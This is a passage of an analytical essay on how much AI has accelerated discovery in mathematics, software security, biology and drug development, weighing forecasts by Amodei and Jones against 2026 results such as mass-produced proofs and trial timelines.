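### A century of biology in a decade

Despite these limits, Amodei guessed that such AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He argued that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR. He thought more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

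He had several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries come from skill rather than luck or the number of experiments. Some came much later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Many began as small projects that few people believed in. Most don't depend on one another, so machines could work on them in parallel.

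The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because some of the 25 years was a wait for data, the second of Amodei's own limits. Biologists noticed the strange repeated sequences in 1987, but they realised that these were part of an immune system only in the 2000s, when databases held enough viral DNA to reveal the matches. People who make several discoveries may also owe some of their later success to the funding and equipment that the first one brought. Amodei's point about tools is stronger, because a new instrument can speed up thousands of later projects. A small amount of good thinking in the right place could therefore have a very large effect.

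Amodei was "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but open to the idea that it could fit 1,000 years into 5 to 10 years. The two views are consistent if experiments limit how soon a project can finish but not how many projects can run at once. If a treatment needs four successive rounds of tests that take a year each, it will take at least four years, however intelligent the researchers are. A thousand treatments could be tested in the same four years, but only with a thousand times the laboratory space, staff and patients. Jones holds the research budget fixed, so his model excludes expansion on that scale.

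Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years is a tenfold speed-up, which is Jones's threshold for transformative AI. The two are compatible if machines take over most of what biologists do, as Amodei assumes they will. He objects to treating AI as a way of analysing data and describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents methods and runs the work through robots or human assistants. But in Jones's model an assistant who follows a machine's instructions is still doing a human task, so Amodei's forecast depends more on how much of biology machines can do without people than on how clever they are. If more than half of the research tasks now done by people need human hands, Jones concludes, even millions of cheap, genius-level machines fall short of a tenfold speed-up at *θ* = −1.

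### Whether better thinking can remove the bottlenecks

Jones takes the list of tasks as given, but a better thinker might change it. Amodei expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects better thinkers to find ways around them over time. For example, they might replace an animal experiment with one on cultured cells, or design an instrument to collect the missing data.

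The model can represent the result of such a change, although it can't predict one. Removing a task has the same effect as a perfect machine doing it instantly and for free. If perfect machines did all the tasks that machines do now, and better planning made a quarter of the human tasks unnecessary, progress would speed up fourfold, just as if machines had taken over that quarter. This corresponds to the researcher who sees which experiments to skip. Assessing a machine task by task will therefore underestimate it if it finds a different way to reach the goal.

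New tools can also create work. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who discussed Jones's paper, points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work. If an AI produces ten times as many hypotheses, someone has to decide which ones to test. Neither Jones nor Amodei has a way to estimate whether the tasks that disappear will outnumber the new ones.

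Given Jones's arithmetic, how quickly machines master the last human tasks is especially important. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects this to happen fast. Developers can collect examples of tasks a model does badly and train the next model on them, and he says this often fixes a weakness within months. The method will probably be slower for research judgement, where success is hard to score, and manual tasks will also require robots.

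### What Amodei has repeated and revised

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) again wrote that AI could cure most major diseases, this time within the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of sufficiently powerful AI, so the newer wording is, if anything, bolder. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he repeated his suggestion that economies might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Growth that fast would be transformative by Jones's definition, or close to it, and would require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in most of the economy as well as in research.

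Amodei has changed his mind about how much AI will speed up AI research. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, he predicted that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. By September 2026 he was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He now wants companies to slow down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while still rejecting a pause. His new view is compatible with the footnote's other claim, that factors besides intelligence will determine the pace of science outside AI.

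Amodei also seems more worried about institutions than he was in 2024. Back then, he thought a very effective drug could get through testing and approval in about a year, which would leave time for "a few tries" within the decade. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he put the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years, and warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" the system. He expects simulation to replace some tests, and drugs with larger benefits to need smaller trials. At the present pace, though, a drug that entered the pipeline at the start of his 5 to 10 years would come out near the end, with no time for a second try.

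## Fields where the whole cycle runs on computers: mathematics, algorithms and software

People who do mathematics, design algorithms or look for flaws in software can form an idea, try it out and make the decisive check on a computer, without waiting for cells to grow or for a regulator to approve a trial. In terms of Amdahl's law, the share of the work that machines can speed up is close to 1. This makes these fields the cleanest test of whether human thought was limiting discovery. If it was, a large supply of machine thought should produce a surge of results without new instruments or data.

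DeBardeleben describes two early signs that AI systems can improve on known mathematical results. In FunSearch, a language model wrote programs and an automatic evaluator scored them. The system made the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method from 1969, which nobody had improved on in 56 years, takes 49.

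### Propose, formalise, check and try again

The loop works even when amateurs run it by hand. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving the problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Price asked one chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy check the answer, and repeated this until a solution looked right to him.

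On Christmas morning the pair announced that AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728 that nobody could find in the literature, and a tool called Aristotle verified its logic.

A formal proof checker such as Lean checks a language model's proof much more reliably than a second model, which may miss the same errors as the first. The model writes the theorem in Lean's language and then the proof. Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions and the steps before it. If one doesn't, Lean reports where the proof failed, and the model rewrites that part and submits it again. Errors slow the model down, but they can't build up unnoticed over a long proof.

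Lean doesn't check whether a formal theorem means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a conjecture may be far easier to prove than the conjecture itself. A company can also overstate what a theorem proves. In September OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found the published result narrower than the announcement, and OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize for the problem.

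Until this summer, formalising proofs was the slow step. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally checked until November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in early September, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

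### From ten results to 372

On 1 August OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), with results ranging from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. According to a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model used about $2,000 worth of tokens to find all ten solutions. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model formalised them. OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. A commentator at Understanding AI guessed that it had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems it tried.

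In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI also reported the number of problems attempted. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that time at $100 to $1,000.

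| Date in 2026 | Company | Open problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 from Erdős | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 from Erdős | 9 | 2.5% |
| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 from most areas of mathematics | 372, including partial solutions | 9% |

The share depends on which problems a company picks, so the table is only loose evidence of a trend. Leech and colleagues cite a 45 per cent success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They count 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, so full solutions make up about 6 per cent of all the problems the model tried.

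Failed attempts also cost money. If each failure used as much computing as the average success, each result took about 32 hours of thinking in total and cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a university, since a mathematician may spend years on one such problem.

The results were substantial. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Xiaolei Wu recalls finding almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list for that field. The model also proved that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, extending a famous 1970 theorem about solutions in whole numbers.

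OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 others by 10 October, which they call normal for research at the frontier. These 17 manuscripts put the share with errors at about 2 per cent at least, since nobody could have read more than a fraction of the 722 in four days.

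Formal proofs protect against this kind of mistake. Leech and colleagues found complete formal proofs for 42 per cent of the problems, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. OpenAI had promised to keep adding them, so the two counts may have been made on different days. Without a formal proof, an error can spread quickly to results that build on it. The proof about fractions, for instance, relies on two other new theorems from the same release.

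### The Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's model only partly solved the most famous problem in the October release, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places all of them on the centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule them out only in thin, narrowing slivers at the strip's edges. The model proved in 199 pages that none lies to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8.

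The position of the zeros limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number. Ignoring smaller factors, the October theorem limits the difference to *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹². Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the October theorem an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the hypothesis itself. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation.

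Forty-five days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with internal Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The announcement, quoted in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), credits a person "working with Claude". Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

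The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions, ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version appeared five days after the announcement. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

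It is hard to say how much of such a proof belongs to the machine. Epoch AI counts a problem in *open problems*, its benchmark of 50 unsolved questions, as solved by AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. It rejected one solution because the solvers said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the machine reasoning. Alpöge's guidance might raise the same difficulty. But the division of credit matters little to the question of bottlenecks, because mathematicians had already worked on the hypothesis for 167 years and the new factor in 2026 was the supply of machine thought.

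### Counting the problems that fell

A single proof could be a lucky exception, so djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. AI or people working with it had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

The earlier pace was therefore less than one a year, against 64 a year now, a rise of about 70-fold. AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* supports this baseline. It looked at conjectures on Wikipedia and found that about half of those still open were resolved each century, which is about 0.7 a year for every 100 open problems. This estimate has its own biases, since conjectures settled quickly rarely become famous.

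The 70-fold figure probably overstates the change for mathematics as a whole. Mentions measure a problem's fame, and companies have good reason to use the most computing on famous problems. Some problems are also closely related, so one proof can remove several from the list. Six months is a short period, and OpenAI published many of its results on one day, regardless of when its model found them. But even a sevenfold change would be huge for a field that gained no new instruments.

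Machines are doing more in this surge than clearing away false conjectures by finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through cases, something computers have always been good at. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 per cent, in the October release.

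The surge also appears when problems are counted by importance instead of fame. By Leech and colleagues' count, the October release covered 90 of the ProofAtlas *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), though many of the solutions were only partial. But language models ranked that list by comparing problems in pairs, and they may have favored the kind of problem that language models can solve.

### Software flaws, theorems and records

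In August, METR compared mathematics with other fields in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looking for a change of pace around January 2026 in every public data series it could find. The discovery of software security flaws accelerated most sharply. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

| Software | Flaws made public in 2025 | Flaws made public in 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
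|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold |

According to the records, AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's. Some people who find flaws may not mention that they used AI, and fear of AI may also have led companies to spend more on older methods.

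Many of the newly found flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found 45 per cent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attacks can follow a discovery by months or years, so that gap may close.

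METR was more cautious about mathematics, concluding that it had probably accelerated somewhat. Across several well-known lists of open problems, it found three solved with AI in 2026. The number of new combinatorics preprints doubled between January and July, but a preprint may contain very little. Given the results since August, METR's conclusion is much too cautious.

METR followed seven optimisation records and found no clear change in the pace of progress. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, became only 0.6 per cent faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 9 to 13 per cent in each of the three years before. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

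One of the seven has since changed a lot. Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω operations, and mathematicians had been trying to lower ω since 1969. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by 2^ω, which is 8 for the school method (ω = 3) and 5.17 for the record METR listed (ω = 2.371339). In October OpenAI published a method with ω = 9/4, which lowers the factor to 4.76. On 24 November it added a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent fell by 0.121 in one step, about 50 times the combined reduction from six human improvements since 2010.

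Another series, which METR did not include, also sped up. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest network in which no point has more than *d* links and any point can reach any other in at most *k* steps. With three links and two steps, the largest network has ten points: a starting point, its three neighbours, and two more neighbours for each of those. For most larger values nobody knows the answer, and a public table lists the largest network found so far for 126 combinations of *d* and *k*.

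According to DeBardeleben, contributors replaced records 192 times in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the table's 126 cells. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete, so the comparison with earlier years misses some advances, and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause. This count also somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the cells that changed did so 2.4 times on average, as people overtook records that were only months old.

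### Why the pace differed

METR suggests four reasons for the uneven pattern: how much people spend on running AI in each field, how well the work suits language models, how much companies keep secret, and how good the data are. Later results help test these explanations.

Spending explains less than one might expect. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing software flaws. But Leech and colleagues estimate that trying all 4,000 problems in the October project would have cost at most about $4 million, excluding the result on the Riemann hypothesis, which took a special effort. The researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had used a great many tokens on the contest to train a language model quickly but had achieved little.

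Secrecy explains some of the pattern. The matrix exponent looked stuck in August, and the public learned of the new method only when OpenAI chose to release it. AI companies also have commercial reasons to hide better ways of training models. They do sometimes reveal gains, one of which illustrates Amdahl's law. AlphaEvolve made one component of Google's training software 23 per cent faster, but this cut the training time of its Gemini models by only 1 per cent, which implies that the component accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Nobody has a similar motive to hide improvements to Stockfish, whose developers share the code freely, yet its progress had not sped up either.

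Poor data may hide a change in some series. Gurobi publishes one figure a year, and nobody has beaten the record in a well-known compression contest since October 2023. But poor data can't explain why Stockfish shows no change, because a tester measures every new version with 20,000 games.

The nature of the work seems to explain the most. Large programs contain many undiscovered flaws, and each one an agent finds adds to the count, regardless of what other agents have found. Open problems are similar, since a model that fails on nine out of ten can still solve hundreds. A single record is different because each improvement has to beat the best result so far, by people or machines, and the remaining gains tend to be small. The degree–diameter table fits this explanation because, although it is a set of optimisation problems, it has 126 separate records, and few people had worked on most of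 them.

How well a result can be checked also matters. Lean can confirm that a theorem about matrix multiplication holds for matrices of any size. A change to a chess program may need thousands of games before anyone can tell whether it helps, and it has to work with the rest of the program. METR listed the matrix exponent among the optimisations, but results about it can be checked like other theorems, so its sudden fall gives little evidence about when practical software will speed up. A lower exponent does not necessarily make any real program faster, because it describes only extremely large matrices.

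Much of the October release is just as far from practical use. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, says in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct application for any of the release's results. One result is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which computers use to process sound and images. Going by the formula alone, the algorithm would save less than a billionth of one per cent of the work on a billion data points. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people, or AI models, understand them.

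### Solving problems and choosing them

Mathematics in 2026 came close to the ideal test, in which a mature field gets far more thinking and little else changes. The burst of results is strong evidence that human thought was the bottleneck in solving problems people had already posed.

It also suggests why, since many of the proofs combine known methods that few people would have thought to bring together. In May, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite technique in the solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. We would expect this if the burden of knowledge had been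 holding mathematics back, because the methods were in print but no one person knew them all.

It is much less clear whether human thought is also the bottleneck on choosing problems and building theories. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, accepts that machines may increasingly produce the proofs but holds that the purpose of mathematics is still to ask questions and to understand. Sauer warns his colleagues that if they retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, their role would keep shrinking.

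The October release can't settle this, because people had posed all the problems. A model's solving a tenth of the questions on a list doesn't show that it could write a good list. Henry Wilton, who called the release a tsunami, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. OpenAI did publish the number of attempts, but the selection matters more here, because if experts picked questions that looked important and within reach, they had already done part of the thinking.

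Some evidence suggests that machine proofs can lead to new mathematics. Soon after the May result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture. The idea came from a machine, but people recognized that it could be applied elsewhere. Similarly, in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, models were better at carrying out research than at judging what was worth doing.

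That weakness may not last. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery despite knowing almost every recorded fact. About a year later the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the May proof to a leading mathematics journal without hesitation. People who now say that machines can't build theories are making a similar prediction from similar evidence. They have a better reason for it, however, because models can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct but have no program that can check whether a theory is worth having.

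Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thinks mathematics could run short of good problems if machines keep solving problems without learning to pose good ones. In September, Tao (2026) compared good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but almost none would teach anybody anything. Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would solve 99 per cent of current questions by the end of the year. That looks very unlikely, since most of djbinder's top 100 problems were still open in December. But if 64 were solved a year, the rest of the list would last only about another year.

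Auffinger thinks other fields can supply mathematicians with good problems. He has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, computer scientists and physicists, and says that many of the biologists' questions need mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Attempts to understand how genes drift through a population, for example, led to a new class of random processes.

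## Fields that must wait for the physical world: biology, medicine, materials and physics

Mathematics can describe how genes drift through a population, but researchers must wait for animals to breed to see whether a real population behaves that way. In biology, medicine, materials science and much of physics, the decisive tests happen in the physical world, and faster thinking doesn't speed them up. How much AI can accelerate these fields depends on how much of the waiting can happen in parallel and how much better thinking could avoid.

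### What the waiting consists of

Much of biology can move only as fast as cells grow. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, notes that human cells divide about once a day and the bacterium *E. coli* about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is 20 days for human cells and less than seven hours for the bacterium. A mouse generation takes about ten weeks, so a laboratory that needs five generations to combine the right genes in one animal waits about a year. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that some mouse models of disease give no useful results until the animals are old.

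Researchers running medical trials must wait for people to fall ill, recover or die, so the length of a trial varies with the disease. According to *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies*, the average clinical study lasted 3.9 years for drugs against cancer and immune disorders, but 1.1 years for drugs for the eyes and ears.

Physicists and astronomers mostly wait for instruments. For the observing year that began in July 2025, astronomers requested about nine times as many hours on the James Webb Space Telescope as were available. The European laboratory CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first collided protons in 2009. Astronomers also cannot schedule a nearby supernova, and DeBardeleben notes that some missed observations can never be repeated.

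| Wait | Can money run more at once? | Can anyone shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human cells doubling (about a day) | Yes, with more incubators | Sometimes, by using a faster-growing organism |
| Mice growing old (about two years) | Yes, with more cages | Only by measuring something that changes earlier |
| Breeding several generations of mice | More lines of mice, but each generation must follow the last | Sometimes, by editing several genes at once |
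| Patients responding in a trial | Yes, with more hospitals and volunteers | Sometimes, with an earlier outcome |
| Queue for a telescope | Only with another telescope | Yes, for whoever gets priority |
| Building an accelerator | Parts of the work | A little, with more money and staff |

More cages let a laboratory test more treatments in the same two years, but they don't make the mice age faster.

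### A tenfold speed-up and the evidence behind it

Hebenstreit and colleagues divided biomedical research into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publishing the paper, and estimated how much faster it could go if AI helped with all of them. Using rounded figures based on published speed-ups, they estimated that the AI available at the time, once widely adopted, would make both thinking and laboratory work about twice as fast. A far more capable AI with advanced robots would do the eight cognitive tasks 100 times faster and run experiments 25 times faster.

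They applied these factors to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of experiments. Three of the 12 months of experiments are spent waiting for biological processes that nothing can speed up.

| Length of the project in months | Laboratory work as now | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as now | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
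| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the best case, the project takes 3.6 months, ten times faster than today, and cells or animals are growing for three of those months. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that growth takes three months. If the same project had to wait 24 months for mice to age, it would take 57 months now and about 25 in the best case, or 2.3 times faster.

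The evidence for these speed-up factors is thin. Hebenstreit and colleagues found only 20 speed-ups in 16 publications, and most concern a single task under favourable conditions. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours, but writing such articles rarely holds up research. A commercial laboratory's 90-fold figure comes from its own internal data, and one 100-fold figure comes from a PhD student's anecdote. The twofold estimate draws partly on studies of consultants, office writers and programmers. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the estimate also predates the models that produced large numbers of mathematical proofs.

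A protein-engineering project shows how large speed-up factors can arise. It took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months for the usual methods, so the measured speed-up was at most twofold. The researchers thought that better planning could cut the project to two months, and that a laboratory running continuously could finish in one or two weeks. The last estimate implies a speed-up of 15-fold to 50-fold, which nobody has demonstrated.

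The eight biomedical researchers in the survey judged the 100-fold and 25-fold factors against projects they had led. Seven thought the factor for running experiments was too high, and seven said the same about forming hypotheses. So did all seven who answered the question on experimental design. They found large gains more believable for paperwork, and four of the eight accepted a 100-fold speed-up in writing manuscripts. Their doubts about experiments are well founded. One researcher's project had needed blood from 200 people and another's had measured an effect three months after treatment, and those waits would remain. Their doubts about hypotheses look weaker after a year in which models found new combinations of ideas in mathematics, although a biological hypothesis is much harder to check than a proof.

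### A drug from first idea to approval

Drug development is the best-documented kind of research in which biology sets the pace. A drug that looks promising in the laboratory goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many more patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

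The trial phase lengths below come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and the success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The first row uses Hebenstreit and colleagues' range for conventional drug discovery.

| Stage | Usual length | Share that succeed | Candidates entering per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea to a candidate ready for safety tests | 5–6 years | Not given | Not given |
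| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | 15 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | 7.1 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | 2.0 |
| Regulator's decision | 1.3 years | 92% | 1.1 |

These figures add up to about 16 years. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 14 years in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, so the table describes a programme slightly slower than average.

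The four success rates multiply to 6.7 per cent. For 18 large companies, Schuhmacher and colleagues found that 14.3 per cent of drugs entering trials won approval. Their figure is probably higher mainly because they counted only each drug's first approval. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and succeeds with one, they record one success, while counting each disease separately gives one success and four failures.

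Nobody has measured how much of a drug programme consists of thinking, but half of the years before trials and a tenth of the trial phases seem reasonable guesses. If that thinking took no time, the programme would take about 12.3 years instead of 16, making it about 1.3 times as fast. If the regulator also decided instantly, it would take about 11 years.

Better thinking could do more by picking candidates that fail less often. Each approved drug now requires about 68 candidate-years of trials and review (the number of candidates entering each stage times the stage's length, summed over all stages). Doubling the Phase II success rate to 56 per cent would cut this to 38, so the same amount of testing would yield 1.8 times as many drugs. Costs would fall by less, because Phase III trials are the most expensive and each approval would still need two of them. If no candidate ever failed, the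 same testing would yield 6.5 times as many drugs, but each drug would still spend 10.5 years in trials and review.

Patients with a particular disease might also get a drug sooner. A company that tries candidates one after another loses about six years whenever one fails at the end of Phase II, and a better first choice would avoid that wait. If the company can test several at once, better choices mostly save money. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75 per cent of the cost of developing drugs to failures, so eliminating them would cut the cost of each drug to a quarter. But the number of drugs approved per dollar of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, so even that would only restore the productivity of about 18 years ago.

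AI seems to have improved the Phase I success rate already. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I, well above the rate for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. If all drugs passed Phase I at that 75 per cent rate and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent. Roland warns that the group of AI-enabled drugs is small, and success rates across the industry have not changed.

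The pattern makes sense, because most of these companies used AI to design a molecule against a known biological target. A better molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach the right tissue. But it won't treat the disease if the target has little to do with it, and that usually becomes clear in Phase II.

There is good evidence that choosing a better target helps. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked their target to the disease. The companies could have known about the genetic link before trials began.

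None of this has made the industry faster yet. In 2025, trials got longer and the gaps between them grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Roland says slow patient enrolment is an important cause.

### An AI-designed drug in Phase III

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the most advanced test of whether AI can shorten drug development. The disease gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The company reported reaching a drug candidate in 18 months, compared with the usual five to six years or more.

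The trials have gone only a little faster than usual. The first volunteer in Phase I took the drug in February 2022, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in Phase III on 9 September 2026. That interval was about four years and seven months, compared with the usual 5.9 years for the first two phases. If the remaining stages take their usual 4.6 years, approval would come in 2031. AI would then have saved about four years before the trials and a little over one year during them, though a small company in a hurry might have saved some of that time without AI.

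Nobody knows yet whether the drug works. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12-week Phase II trial of 71 patients. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could explain much of the difference. Trials in this disease usually follow patients for a year because the lungs decline slowly, and designing a better molecule doesn't shorten that time.

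### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory combines a robot that carries out experiments with a program that chooses them. People first decide what to improve and which settings the robot may vary, such as the ingredients of a catalyst. The robot makes and measures a few samples. The program then fits a statistical model to the results, which predicts the outcome of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It picks the next experiment with a rule such as

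score = predicted result + *κ* × uncertainty

A larger *κ* makes the robot favour unfamiliar settings. Suppose one mixture has a predicted yield of 70 per cent, give or take 2, and another 64 per cent, give or take 10. With *κ* at 1, they score 72 and 74, so the robot tries the less familiar one. It measures the result, updates the model and repeats the process, without needing a person at night.

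In *A Mobile Robotic Chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone and colleagues used this method to look for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. Their robot moved around an ordinary laboratory and ran 688 experiments in eight days. It found a mixture six times as active as the ones it started with. Each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand, so Hebenstreit and colleagues put the speed-up at about 40 times.

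The robot was no faster at individual experiments. It handled 16 samples at once, so it ran the 688 experiments in 43 batches of about four and a half hours each, roughly the half day a chemist would need for one experiment. Running samples in parallel made the work 16 times faster, and working around the clock accounts for most of the remaining factor of 2.7. Three chemists working in shifts with a 16-place rack could have come close to the same speed. The gain is modest when a robot follows the same steps as a person and does less work in parallel. For example, one robotic system made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

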